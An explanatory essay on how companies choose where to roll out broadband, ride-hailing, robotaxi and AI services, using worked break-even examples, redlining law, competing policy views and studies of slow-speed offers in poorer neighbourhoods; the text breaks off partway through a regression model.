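# Where commercial AI services are offered first, and who is left out

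## How a company decides where to offer a service

A service's rollout is the order in which a company makes it available in different places. Companies rarely start everywhere at once. Each new neighbourhood needs cable, vehicles or staff before it brings in any money, so a company usually begins where it expects to earn most, then expands outwards or stops. Some neighbourhoods therefore get a service years before others, and some never get it. Companies that sell AI services face the same choice whenever the service depends on local equipment.

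Most of the evidence on how companies choose where to offer a service comes from broadband, ride-hailing and robotaxis. Broadband is high-speed internet access, which reaches homes over fibre, cable, telephone wire, radio or satellite. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft connect passengers with drivers who use their own cars. Their software sets the fare and picks the car, and they use machine learning to forecast where people will want rides. A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. AI drives it using data from the car's sensors, and the operating company owns or controls the whole fleet.

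In August 2023, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, launched the first full-time commercial robotaxi service in the United States, in San Francisco, according to Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*. By September 2026 it was offering rides in 14 cities (Waymo, 2026). Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run large robotaxi programmes in Chinese cities including Wuhan and Shenzhen (*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, 2026).

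### What a coverage map leaves out

A service is available in a place if a customer there can buy it. Availability is separate from quality (such as connection speed or the wait for a car), from price, and from take-up, which is the share of people or households who buy the service where it is available. A neighbourhood can have full availability and very low take-up.

The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), publishes a National Broadband Map that shows every home and small business as a dot. The dot is green if at least one provider reports offering service there and red if none does. Clicking on it shows the providers, their technology and their maximum advertised speeds. The map doesn't show prices or how many households subscribe. Providers can report availability from their own network records, but measuring take-up requires counting customers, and measuring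 actual quality requires tests inside the home. Even the availability data depends partly on trusting providers. They are supposed to list only places they can connect within ten business days, but *Another Nuance of FCC Broadband Maps*, a post on the telecoms blog POTs and PANs, describes how it took 45 days to persuade Comcast just to survey a Florida house whose neighbours all had Comcast already.

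The size of the gap in internet access depends on whether it is measured by availability alone or also by affordability and connection quality. In August 2026 the FCC reported that 96.9% of people in the US could get a ground-based connection of at least 100 megabits per second (Mbps) for downloads and 20 for uploads, which left about 10.6 million people without one. The agency did not analyse affordability or adoption because it considered them outside its legal reporting requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026). Anna Gomez, its only Democratic commissioner, disagreed, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026) that a network has little value to people who cannot afford it or get a usable connection from it. Her main example was satellite service, which is nominally available to 99.7% of the population at 100/20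 Mbps. Fewer than half of satellite users experienced those speeds in 2025, and some new customers in crowded areas faced one-off fees of up to $1,500.

*Comments to the FCC Regarding Its Inquiry on Deployment of Advanced Telecommunications* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, cited government data in which lack of available service accounts for less than 3% of the digital divide, the gap between people who are online and people who are not. Lack of interest and affordability together account for 71%. These figures are a good reason to look beyond coverage, but company decisions about where to build still matter, because a household whose only option is a slow line counts as having "available" service and may reasonably have little interest in it. The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* reported that CenturyLink charged $50 a month for speeds ranging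 from 0.5 to 200 Mbps in a single city.

A robotaxi's operational design domain is the set of roads, places and conditions in which it is designed, and under California's rules permitted, to operate without a driver. The service area is the part of that domain where the company offers rides, and the geofence is its digital boundary, beyond which the car will not carry passengers. The service area can be far smaller than the domain. In August 2026 California approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, to Sacramento and to Southern California as far as the Mexican border, but the company said it would not launch in all of those places immediately (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). People who live inside the geofence may also have to wait for access. When service began in San Diego and Tampa in September, Waymo admitted riders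 gradually from a list of tens of thousands, then opened the app to everyone there in mid-October.

### A worked example: fibre in two neighbourhoods

The economics are easiest to see with fibre, because most of the cost comes before the first customer. Suppose that a company spends $1,000 to "pass" a home, meaning to run cable close enough that it could connect the home on request. Connecting a home that subscribes costs another $700. Each subscriber brings in $3,200 over the years they stay, after running costs and in today's money. All these figures are illustrative. If s is the take-up, then

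profit per home passed = (3,200 − 700) × s − 1,000 = 2,500s − 1,000.

The company breaks even when s is 40%. In a neighbourhood where half the households subscribe, it makes a profit of $250 for every home passed, including homes that never sign up. Where 30% subscribe, it loses $250 per home passed. A company that decides on this basis will build in the first neighbourhood and skip the second. Serving only the areas where expected revenue exceeds cost is called selective entry, and a company can do it without holding any opinion about the people who live there.

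IEEE ComSoc's *Deep Dive*, a comparison of AT&T's and Verizon's fibre businesses, does the same calculation per subscriber. If construction costs $1,000 per home passed, it costs $2,500 per subscriber at 40% take-up and $2,000 at 50%. The threshold is 40% because, in the example, a subscriber is worth exactly $2,500 after connection.

Real take-up is close enough to the threshold that the choice of neighbourhood matters. Converge Digest puts average US fibre take-up at 46.5% where the provider is the first to arrive. With the example's costs, that would earn about $160 a home. In markets with a second fibre provider, combined take-up rises to about 61%. If the two companies split those customers evenly, each has 30.5% and loses almost $240 a home. So a neighbourhood can be profitable for one network but not for two, and its residents may get fibre without much competition.

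If the cost of passing a home doubles to $2,000, the break-even take-up rises to 80%, and the neighbourhood that earned $250 a home at 50% take-up loses $750 a home. Cost differences of this size are common. The Fiber Broadband Association's *2025 Fiber Deployment Cost Annual Report* found median costs of $18 a foot for underground cable and $8 a foot for cable on poles, so burying a cable costs more than twice as much as hanging it. The cost per home also rises with the distance between homes. At $18 a foot, 55 feet of trench per home costs about $1,000, and 110 feet costs about $2,000. Rural building tends to cost less per foot, but each home needs more feet of cable.

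In this example, the fall in take-up from 50% to 30% costs the company $500 per home, while the doubling of construction cost costs it $1,000. A comparison of rich and poor neighbourhoods that ignores construction cost could therefore mistake its effect for an effect of income, or miss an effect of income because construction costs less in the poor neighbourhoods.

### Why profitable places can wait

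A neighbourhood above the threshold may still wait a long time for service because money to build is limited. Take two neighbourhoods of 10,000 homes each, one with an expected take-up of 50% and the other of 45%. Both are profitable, since the first would earn $2.5 million and the second $1.25 million. But building the first and connecting its 5,000 subscribers ties up $13.5 million, so a company with $15 million to spend this year will build there and leave the second waiting. If a new 50% neighbourhood turns up in another city every year, the 45% neighbourhood will keep waiting, even though the company would never lose money by serving it. From the outside, this looks the same as being below the threshold, but the remedy is different because the 45% neighbourhood is already profitable and lacks priority for construction money.

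*Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) models a profit-seeking robotaxi operator that chooses which streets to equip for driverless cars and which trips to serve, within limits on infrastructure spending and total vehicle time. One set of runs used Manhattan taxi trips from May 2024, about 200,000 a day, with a budget of $600,000 for streets and 16,000 vehicle-hours. When vehicle time is short, each hour has a shadow price, which is the profit it could earn in its best other use. The operator turns down trips that would earn less per hour than this, even if they cover their own costs. Manhattan is unusually dense and the operator is hypothetical, so the model is better evidence of how profitable trips can go unserved than of which neighbourhoods a real company would serve last.

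Regulation, as well as profit, affects the order in which places get a service. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, but it moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules on robotaxis, according to Claims Journal (2026). CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) quotes the company as designing service areas around "the places you actually need to go and want to go". That explanation is consistent with a company following demand, but it includes no figures on revenue or cost, and almost any boundary could fit it.

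### What three remedies do to the sum

Governments that want service in the 30% neighbourhood have several options. They usually justify these measures on the grounds of universal service, the aim of giving everyone access to a basic service at an affordable price.

The simplest option is a construction grant. A payment of $250 for each home passed eliminates the loss in the 30% neighbourhood and lowers the break-even take-up from 40% to 30%. But if the government pays the same grant everywhere, the company also collects it in the 50% neighbourhood, where it would have built anyway, and its profit there doubles to $500 a home. The grant also does not raise take-up, so 70% of households in the 30% neighbourhood still do not subscribe after the fibre is built.

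A bill subsidy makes the service cheaper for the customer. If it raises take-up from 30% to 40%, the company breaks even without a grant. A grant of $250 per home costs the public $25,000 for every 100 homes, or $625 for each of the 40 subscribers over the whole time they stay. A bill subsidy that achieves the same result for less than $625 per subscriber saves public money and also brings ten more households online. However, 30 of those 40 subscribers would have paid full price, and nobody knows beforehand how many others a given discount will attract. Where passing a home costs $2,000, a ten-point rise in take-up is far too small for the company to break even.

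The third option is a build-out requirement, a legal or contractual duty to extend a network to stated places by a stated date. If the company must serve both neighbourhoods and they have equal numbers of homes, the $250 a home it earns in the stronger one covers the $250 a home it loses in the weaker one. This is a cross-subsidy, in which profit from one group of customers or places pays for losses on another. The government spends nothing, but the company makes no profit. With twice as many homes in the 30% area as in the 50% area, it loses about $83 a home overall and would do better to stay out of the city. The cross-subsidy also fails if a rival with no such duty enters the stronger neighbourhood and the first company's take-up there falls to 40%, because that leaves no profit to cover the losses in the weaker one.

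| Case | Profit per home where take-up starts at 50% | Profit per home where take-up starts at 30% | Break-even take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $250 | −$250 | 40% |
| Passing a home costs $2,000 | −$750 | −$1,250 | 80% |
| Grant of $250 per home passed | $500 | $0 | 30% |
| Bill subsidy adding 10 points to take-up | $500 | $0 | 40% |
| Duty to serve both, equal numbers of homes | $250 | −$250, covered by the other area | 40% on average |

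### Why ride services need density

A ride service does not need to lay cable, and a car that finds no passengers in one district can drive to another. But passengers want a car within a few minutes, so the company has to keep idle cars nearby, which earn nothing while they wait.

How near the closest car will be depends on how many idle cars there are per square mile, here called d. Kleywegt and Shao (2021), in *Optimizing Pricing, Repositioning, En-Route Time, and Idle Time in Ride-Hailing Systems*, set out the standard calculation. Scatter idle cars at random over a large area. The chance that there is no car within distance r of the passenger is e^(−πdr²), and adding up that probability over all distances gives the average straight-line distance to the nearest car:

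average distance = 1 / (2√d).

Dixon (2002) gives the same result for randomly scattered points in general, and statisticians have also applied it to trees in a forest. Ride-hailing researchers call it the square root law, as in *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025).

If idle cars are scattered at random, the nearest one is on average a quarter of a mile away in a straight line when there are four per square mile, and half a mile away when there is one. On a street grid, the distances are about a quarter longer, roughly 0.31 and 0.63 miles. Real cars are not scattered at random, and a company can shorten the trip to a passenger by spacing them evenly. But cutting the number of cars to a quarter still doubles the distance if the pattern of spacing stays the same.

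Quiet areas have fewer customers, and they also need more idle cars per trip to match the waiting times in busy areas. Suppose each square mile of a busy district produces 40 trip requests an hour, and the company keeps four idle cars there. Each square mile of a quiet district produces ten requests an hour. If the company keeps the same ratio of cars to requests, the quiet square mile gets one idle car, which has to travel twice as far to reach a passenger. Matching the busy district's wait would take four idle cars, or four times as many per trip. The extra cost falls on passengers through fares, on drivers through unpaid time, or on the company.

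Long pick-ups also leave fewer cars available, because a car on its way to a distant passenger cannot carry anyone else. In Kleywegt and Shao's model, a passenger whose nearest idle car is beyond a set distance is told that no car is available. A request can therefore fail even when it comes from inside the service area.

Drivers who choose their own location add to the imbalance. Ghili and Kumar (2021), in *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness*, describe two opposing forces. Drivers spread out to avoid long waits for the next request, but they also cluster because having more drivers in an area shortens the trip to each passenger. As a result, dense areas attract a larger share of drivers than of demand, and each driver who leaves a quiet area makes it less attractive to those who remain. The company can offset this through fares and driver pay, but in the model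 it profits most by correcting only part of the skew, since it too loses from long pick-ups.

The theory is hard to test because nobody records the rides that people wanted and could not get. Ghili and Kumar instead compared trips into and out of each area, assuming that most people who take a trip also make a return trip. If a company carries many people into an area and few out, its cars are probably hard to get there. In New York data on Uber, Lyft and Via from July 2017 to December 2019, the ratio of outgoing to incoming rides was lower in less busy areas, and the gap was wider for the smaller companies. Ghili and Kumar estimated that a company needed roughly 3.3 to 3.6 million rides a month in New York to avoid this imbalance, about the size Lyft reached in mid-2018. The evidence is indirect, but the pattern held after they allowed for borough and type of area. The results imply that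 breaking up a large ride-hailing company could leave outer neighbourhoods with worse service.

A robotaxi company has no independent drivers to persuade, so it can send cars wherever it likes, but it still pays for empty miles, those driven without a passenger. Abdelhalim analysed about 14 million Waymo trips in California between August 2023 and December 2025 and found that cars carried a passenger for only about 54% of miles. As the service grew, empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8 and the time between trips shortened. Both changes are consistent with economies of density, and Abdelhalim considers growth in the fleet and in ridership the likely reason for the drop in pick-up mileage. However, the share of miles with a passenger stopped improving in mid-2025, at 55 to 57%. The public data are monthly and statewide, so they cannot show how empty miles differ between neighbourhoods.

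### Redlining, disparate treatment and disparate impact

The 40% threshold applies to a forecast, because the company does not know before it builds how many households will subscribe. The way it makes this forecast is one place where discrimination can enter.

Redlining means withholding a service from a neighbourhood because of who lives there. The word comes from maps that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US federal body, drew in the 1930s to grade neighbourhoods for mortgage risk. The maps showed the "best" areas in green and the "hazardous" ones in red. The corporation explicitly based its grades on residents' race and wealth, among other factors, and people often could not get mortgages for homes in red areas, as The Markup recounts.

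Lawyers in the United States distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination against a protected group, such as a racial group. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy harms a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. Disparate impact alone is unlawful under some statutes but not others.

In the fibre example, a company that expects 50% take-up in a mostly Black neighbourhood but refuses to build there because of the residents' race is engaging in disparate treatment, and it gives up $250 a home by doing so. If it applies the same rule everywhere, building wherever expected take-up exceeds 40%, there is no disparate treatment, but there may well be disparate impact if the neighbourhoods below that line are disproportionately Black. A company that lowers its forecast because residents are Black, without checking whether they would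 subscribe, is also engaging in disparate treatment, even if its only aim is profit.

"Digital redlining" applies the term "redlining" to internet service, often more loosely. Researchers have used it to describe the gap between richer, whiter neighbourhoods with upgraded networks and poorer ones without. They can document this gap from addresses and internet speeds, but intent is harder to document because most of the evidence would be inside the company.

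## Three views of why some places are served first

Few people dispute that companies start where they expect to earn most, but people disagree about what happens afterwards to the places left out. Campaigners for poorer neighbourhoods hold the lasting-gap view, that the gap will last unless somebody makes companies serve those neighbourhoods. Market-oriented think tanks hold the delay view, that investment and falling prices will close the gap in time. The software view is that the old pattern of serving the most profitable places first breaks down for AI delivered over the internet, because serving one more place costs almost nothing.

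### The lasting-gap view

The Greenlining Institute, a California group that campaigns for racial and economic justice, applied this view to driverless cars when very few people had ridden in one. *Autonomous Vehicle Heaven or Hell?* (Creger, Espino and Sanchez, 2019) described two futures. In the bad one, wealthy people own driverless cars and everyone else gets heavier traffic, longer commutes and underfunded public transport. In the good one, shared electric fleets replace most private cars and support walking, cycling and buses. Creger said in the institute's announcement of the findings, *Will the Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution Mean Transportation Heaven or Hell?*, that if the market made the key decisions without regulation, "we're headed toward transportation hell".

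Creger and colleagues did not expect shared fleets to spread fairly on their own either. They argued that private operators usually aim at higher-income markets because they expect weak demand, more liability and more damage to vehicles in low-income areas. They based their forecast on an analogy with older services. Internet providers had been slower to upgrade networks in low-income areas, and driverless fleets were likely to follow the same pattern. They wanted regulators to require free or discounted fares for low-income passengers, and to charge privately owned driverless cars fees that would pay for buses, cycling and walking. They drew on more than 200 reports and 30 expert interviews, but acknowledged that research on who would benefit was very limited. At the time, only 400 people in Phoenix were testing Waymo's app.

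Two digital-inclusion groups, which campaign to get more people online, studied one of those older services in Cleveland. *AT&T's Digital Redlining Of Cleveland* (Callahan, 2017) presents their analysis. In 2007, AT&T persuaded Ohio's legislature to end city-by-city licensing of cable television, promising new competition for the cable companies. The new law let providers serve only part of their territory, but it banned them from denying video service to any group because of race or income. AT&T then ran fibre to street cabinets and used the existing copper wire for the last stretch to each home.

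By June 2016 this upgrade, or full fibre, had reached 34% of the census blocks that AT&T served in Cleveland and 61% of those in the rest of the county. Within the city, the upgraded blocks were mostly in middle-income neighbourhoods. The areas around four telephone exchanges with many low-income customers got no street cabinets. AT&T's top advertised speed was 3 Mbps or less in 22% of city blocks, compared with 12% in the rest of the county.

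AT&T responded that it had "continuously invested in expanding service and enhancing speeds", according to Next TV's *AT&T Accused of Digital Redlining in Cleveland*. The maps do not adjust for construction cost or demand, so they cannot show how much of the gap was due to income itself. They are more useful for showing how gaps persist. AT&T had largely finished the upgrade in Cleveland by 2013, and Callahan found no sign that it reached new parts of the city afterwards. Nationally, the company had moved on to full fibre. If a company switches to a newer technology before it has finished installing the last one, the places still waiting for the older one do not get it.

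One gap in service can also lead to another. The Cleveland groups began their research because AT&T was turning residents away from its discount scheme for low-income households. The scheme required a connection of at least 3 Mbps. In many neighbourhoods AT&T had not upgraded its lines enough to deliver that speed, so residents there could not get the discount.

Data may work in a similar way. A robotaxi company has detailed records of trips inside its geofence and none from outside, so it can forecast the return on another car much better in a district it already serves than in one it does not. Political attention may follow investment too. Creger and colleagues noted that the regional boards that allocate transport money often underrepresent low-income residents and people of colour. In Truthout's *Will Self-Driving Cars Take Us to Utopia or Urban Hell?* (2019), Creger also warned that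 private services could "outcompete public transit ridership". Buses would then lose fares and investment, and the people who still depended on them would get worse service.

The discount rule is a documented case, while the arguments about data and politics are plausible but harder to check. However, being skipped by one company makes a neighbourhood more attractive to a rival, which would not have to split the customers with an incumbent.

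Companies usually reply that the places they skip would lose money, but whether a place counts as profitable depends on how much profit the company demands. In the fibre example, a company that insists on earning at least $200 per home passed needs 48% take-up, rather than the 40% needed to break even. It will therefore reject a neighbourhood with 45% take-up, which would have earned it $125 per home. In a filing published by EPIC, a US privacy organisation, Public Knowledge and other consumer groups argued that unreasonable profit standards can perpetuate past discrimination. They supported a proposal from California's regulators to make broadband providers report the rate of return they require.

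Callahan has since put more weight on income than on race. In May 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's rules against digital discrimination because they covered unintended effects. Callahan then argued, in Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity*, that companies such as AT&T openly acknowledge holding back investment where they presume households cannot pay. He asked whether this is an economic excuse or an admission that they discriminate by income.

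Some people who hold the lasting-gap view still think the technology is useful. In *AVs Can Do More*, an opinion piece for Streetsblog USA, Ofir (2026) accepts that driverless cars work well enough and help to prevent crashes. He objects that the industry has used them to build "a better taxi" for people who already have several ways to travel. He argues that without a driver's wages, a transit agency could afford to run a 5 a.m. bus through a sparse suburb. The same saving could therefore help very different people, depending on who decides how to use it.

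### The delay view

The American Action Forum, a centre-right US think tank, told the FCC in its *Comments for the Record* that firms maximise profit by serving any customer who brings in more revenue than they cost, whatever their race or gender. On this account, a company that leaves out a profitable neighbourhood is making a mistake that a competitor can exploit.

ITIF's *Broadband Myths* (2022) similarly concluded from census data that differences in income and barriers to adoption explain broadband availability better than racial discrimination does. It argued that to blame racially motivated decisions is "to misdiagnose the problem". If that is right, help with bills and digital skills should do more than rules about where to build. ITIF and Callahan both think income drives investment, but ITIF treats this as a problem of demand, while Callahan holds the company responsible for how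 it responds.

The International Center for Law & Economics (2023), a US research centre, comes closer than the arguments so far to explaining why a gap should close. It told the FCC that providers cannot afford every profitable investment at once, so they should be free to choose the mix that will "best advance long-term deployment". In the earlier example of a company with $15 million to spend this year, the neighbourhood with 50% take-up eventually earns a profit that the company can spend on the next place. If a rule requires it to start with a neighbourhood of the same size with 30% take-up, it spends $12.1 million, connects 3,000 households instead of 5,000 and loses $2.5 million. It then has too little left to build in the profitable one this year.

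This shows how a duty to serve could slow access overall. But at these costs the 30% neighbourhood is never profitable, so it may never get service. If the cost of passing a home falls from $1,000 to $750, break-even take-up drops to 30%, and any further fall makes the neighbourhood worth serving without a duty or a grant. The delay view therefore depends on costs falling or demand growing, and on early customers paying for the improvements that make this happen.

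Opponents of the FCC's rules also argued that companies would invest less if they had to defend every decision about where to build. ITIF's *Reply Comments to the FCC* (2023) warned that heavy-handed rules would undermine efforts to close the digital divide. The American Action Forum's *Biden Administration’s Plans to Ban Digital Discrimination Will Widen the Digital Divide* made the same case, and argued that it made little sense to discourage investment after Congress had put $42.5 billion into connecting people without service. Both were predictions, and the court struck down the rule before the FCC had used it against any company.

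For driverless cars, the most optimistic forecasts came from RethinkX, a technology think tank. Creger and colleagues cited an estimate that shared electric fleets would cost about a tenth as much as owning a car, saving the average American family more than $5,600 a year. According to Truthout, RethinkX also expected automated taxis to provide 95% of US passenger miles by 2030. Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, so that timetable looks far too short.

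Susan Shaheen, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took a position between the two camps. She told Truthout that many experts expected regulation and markets to shape a long transition, and pointed out that lifts had human operators for several decades. Her comparison fits the delay view, but the length of the delay matters, because a thirty-year wait is not very different from permanent exclusion for a 60-year-old without a car.

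Waymo makes its case in *How Autonomous Driving Could Progress Mobility Equity*. It cites an estimate that up to 4.5 million people in 52 US cities live in "transit deserts", where residents need more transport than they have, and suggests that driverless cars could take them to and from stations. It also uses the Greenlining Institute's definition of accessible transport. Waymo describes only what the technology could do, and gives no dates or neighbourhoods for service.

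Neschke, Torres and Harper (2024), in *Driving Equity*, made this case more cautiously for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, with support from Waymo. They argued that robotaxis could fill gaps in public transport, run when buses do not, and remove the bias of human drivers. In a Phoenix trial for older and disabled people, participants said they would take longer trips if the service area grew. Neschke and colleagues also listed obstacles, including fares, payment methods, language and unfamiliarity with the technology. They cited modelling of Los Angeles and Atlanta in which buses, trains and private cars remained more affordable ways to reach jobs unless robotaxi fares fell drastically. They said the technology's ultimate impact was unclear and its benefits depended on good planning. The paper therefore gives only limited support to the view that the market will close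 the gap unaided.

### What happened with earlier technologies

If early gaps are only a delay, they should shrink as a technology matures, and poorer places should eventually use it as much as richer ones. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, tested both predictions with data from 139 countries on 25 technologies invented between 1779 and 1983, from mechanised spindles to the internet.

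For each technology in each country, they fitted a curve to its use over time, relative to national income. Leaving out adjustments for country-wide trends and labour costs, the equation is

log(use ÷ income) ≈ intensity + steady trend + k × log(years since invention − adoption lag).

The adoption lag is the time a technology takes to reach a country, and a longer lag moves the curve to the right. Intensity of use is how much a country uses the technology, given its income and adoption lag, and lower intensity moves the whole curve down. Because the last term rises steeply at first and then flattens, Comin and Mestieri could estimate when a technology arrived from how quickly its growth was slowing, even where records started late. They kept only the 65% of country and technology pairs that gave a plausible and precise estimate.

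| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag, in years | Average intensity, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Mail | 1840 | 43 | 73% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

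The average lag across all 25 technologies was 42 years, but newer technologies spread much faster. Lags fell by about 0.8% in Western countries and 1.1% elsewhere for each year later that a technology was invented. In 1820 the average lag was 42.5 years longer outside the West than in it. These trends imply a gap of only about three years for a technology invented in 1983. Comin (2016), summarising the research, wrote that mobile phones and the internet reached developed and developing countries within very few years of each other.

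Unlike the lags, intensity of use diverged. Outside the West, it fell by 0.5% relative to the Western level for each later year of invention. The fitted trend falls from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983. The data fit this trend much less closely than the one for lags. Year of invention explains 41% of the variation in lags outside the West but only 11% of the variation in intensity, and in the table cars have a wider gap than the internet. Still, intensity diverged in every alternative calculation that Comin and Mestieri tried, including one that allowed demand for technology to rise faster than income, at rates between 0.37% and 0.89% a year.

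The effect on living standards was large. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their trends into a model of economic growth, the income gap widened by a factor of 2.95, about 75% of the actual increase. Differences in adoption lags produced half of the widening in the nineteenth century. But when the model held intensity of use at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820. Late arrival had most of its effect early on, and differences in use kept widening the gap in the twentieth century.

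The shrinking lags support the delay view, since later technologies reached poorer countries sooner. The growing differences in intensity support one important part of the lasting-gap view, that a place can get a technology and still fall further behind. They do not show that companies' choices were the reason. Comin and Mestieri left the cause open, and intensity in their study also reflects taxes, lobbying, access to credit and missing complements such as roads for cars.

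National figures also don't show differences within a country. If the internet reaches a capital city soon after its invention and a poor rural district twenty years later, the country can still have a short lag. The study is therefore better evidence about what can happen after a technology arrives than about which neighbourhoods a company will serve first.

### The software view and the case for rationing

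The 40% threshold in the fibre example is high because running cable past each home costs so much. An AI company that sells access over the internet does not have to dig a trench or keep an idle car nearby. If making the service available in another town costs $1 per household, and each subscriber is worth $100, the company breaks even when 1% of households subscribe. Developing the system may have cost billions, but that cost is the same whether the company serves one town or a thousand, so it is no reason to leave a town out. On this reasoning, the software view is the same as the delay view, except that the delay is almost zero.

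The argument covers the service itself but not everything a customer needs to use it. Households still need a device and an internet connection, so some gaps in broadband access become gaps in access to AI services. A company may also have to add a language, accept local forms of payment or comply with another country's law. The argument does not apply to robotaxis, because a company can copy its driving software to another city for very little but still has to buy, charge, clean and store the cars.

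The history of earlier technologies supports the software view less than the internet's short lag suggests. Comin and Mestieri note that spindles and mail also needed little capital, yet spindles took 130 years on average to spread. Mobile phone networks, which need a lot of capital, took 14 years. This suggests that other obstacles can hold a technology back even when equipment is cheap. It does not refute the software view, which depends on near-zero costs for each extra customer rather than on low capital costs.

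One could also conclude the opposite, that companies will ration the most capable systems. Even if serving another town costs almost nothing, every request uses chips and electricity. When chips are scarce, each hour of computing has a shadow price, just as each hour of a robotaxi's time does. A company might therefore turn down ordinary customers and sell the time to a bank or keep it for its own research. A developer that fears misuse may also choose staged access, releasing a system to selected users first and to others later or never.

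Both conclusions can be right about different systems. Ordinary models could become cheap everywhere while the strongest ones go to a small group. Access to the strongest models would then depend on a customer's wealth or the developer's trust in them, and a map of service areas would not show this.

### Where the views part

The argument over broadband depends partly on what counts as discrimination. The economist George Ford found no systematic evidence of discrimination by race or income in fibre deployment or broadband speeds. He defined discrimination as treating equally profitable customers differently, according to the Benton Institute's *Digital Discrimination*, which summarises his study. Under this definition, a company can skip a low-income household without discriminating if the low income makes the household less profitable, although Callahan would object. The International Center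 for Law & Economics pointed out that income is correlated with home ownership, computer use and interest in broadband, so a comparison that leaves these out may find discrimination where there is none. But adjusting for everything connected with low income may remove the gap that campaigners care about from the results.

People also disagree about who bears the risks. Ofir argues that empty robotaxis add to traffic, and Creger and colleagues worried about the bus passengers left behind. Waymo, like Neschke and colleagues, expects driverless cars to make streets safer even for people who never ride in them. Neschke and colleagues cite figures showing that Black people made up 12% of the US population but 21% of pedestrian deaths from 2015 to 2019, so careful driverless cars could help them even where few can afford the fare.

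| Disputed point | What would count against the lasting-gap view | What would count against the delay view |
|---|---|---|
| Do income and race matter beyond cost? | Rich and poor areas with similar costs and density get similar service | Areas with similar costs, density and income get different service depending on race |
| Do apps reduce older discrimination? | Apps serve neighbourhoods and passengers that taxis avoided, with similar waits | The same neighbourhoods or passengers still face longer waits or more cancellations |
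| Do service areas spread? | Poorer districts join within a few years, with no duty or subsidy | Companies keep opening in new cities while poorer districts of the first ones stay outside |
| Who bears the risks? | Harms fall mainly on places that already have the service, or streets become safer for everyone | Places without the service get the crashes, traffic or bus cuts for years |
| Does intervention work? | Places covered by a duty get service no sooner than similar places without one | Duties bring service sooner, and investment elsewhere does not fall |

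The last dispute is whether software spreads the way wires and cars did. The software view would be weaker if companies still launched in rich places years before poor ones, because that would mean location still matters to the seller. It would also be weaker if poorer places with good connections and the same AI services used them far less than richer places, repeating the pattern Comin and Mestieri found. The case for rationing would be weaker if developers regularly opened their most capable systems to everyone soon after building them, at prices people on ordinary incomes could pay.

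## Broadband: do income and race matter once cost and density are counted?

A company may skip a poor neighbourhood because building there costs more, because too few residents would subscribe, or because of who lives there. Coverage maps don't show the reason, so researchers have tried to identify it by collecting the offers that providers make to individual addresses and comparing neighbourhoods with similar density, competition and demand.

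### One price, very different speeds

In 2022 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, studied AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink. It chose them because early checks showed that they practised "tier flattening", charging one price for very different speeds. AT&T's cheapest plan cost $55 a month whether it came with 0.8 Mbps or 300 Mbps. AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink sold upgrades only to homes that could already get at least 200 Mbps, so a household with a slow line could not pay more for a faster one.

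The Markup studied 45 cities, the largest in each state that at least one of the four companies served. It drew a random 10% of the addresses in each city's census block groups, which are areas of 600 to 3,000 people. Software then looked up each sampled address in the provider's availability tool and recorded the speed and price of the cheapest plan. About 1.6 million searches produced 1.15 million offers. The other searches were for addresses the provider did not serve. The Markup classed an offer as slow if it was below 25 Mbps, the FCC's minimum for broadband at the time.

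It sorted the addresses in each city by the block group's median income, by its share of white, non-Hispanic residents, and by its grade on the 1930s mortgage maps. It compared the top and bottom quarters for income and race, and compared areas graded "hazardous" with those in the two best grades. It counted a difference of at least five percentage points in the share of slow offers as a disparity.

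Some differences were very large. In Kansas City, Missouri, AT&T offered slow service to 54% of addresses in lower-income areas and 11% in upper-income ones. It offered slow service to 68% of addresses in the city's formerly redlined areas and 12% in the best-graded areas.

The study's headline percentages are based on different sets of cities. Lower-income areas got a disproportionate share of slow offers in 92% of the 38 cities where speeds varied enough to compare. The same was true of areas with the fewest white residents in 66% of 32 cities, after six were excluded for not being diverse enough, and of formerly redlined areas in all 22 cities with digitised redlining maps.

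None of the companies disputed charging the same price for different speeds. AT&T objected that The Markup had ignored its discounted plans and a federal subsidy of $30 a month for low-income households. But only about a third of eligible households in 30 large cities had signed up for the subsidy, and a discount does not make a line faster. USTelecom, an industry group, replied on Verizon's behalf that old networks can cost more to run than fibre. Higher running costs may explain why slow service is not cheap, but they also give companies a reason to replace old lines, so they do not explain why companies replaced them in some neighbourhoods first.

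### Does density explain the gap?

Even after The Markup controlled for household density, which makes neighbourhoods cheaper to wire, AT&T offered slower speeds disproportionately to lower-income areas in three-quarters of the 20 cities examined, according to Fortune's *Internet providers are giving poorer, less white U.S neighborhoods worse connectivity* (2022). AT&T had previously told the FCC that "household density, not median incomes, drives these deployments".

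The Markup also ran a fuller test using logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability that an address gets a slow offer, the model is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × density + b₂ × wired rivals + b₃ × take-up + c × group.

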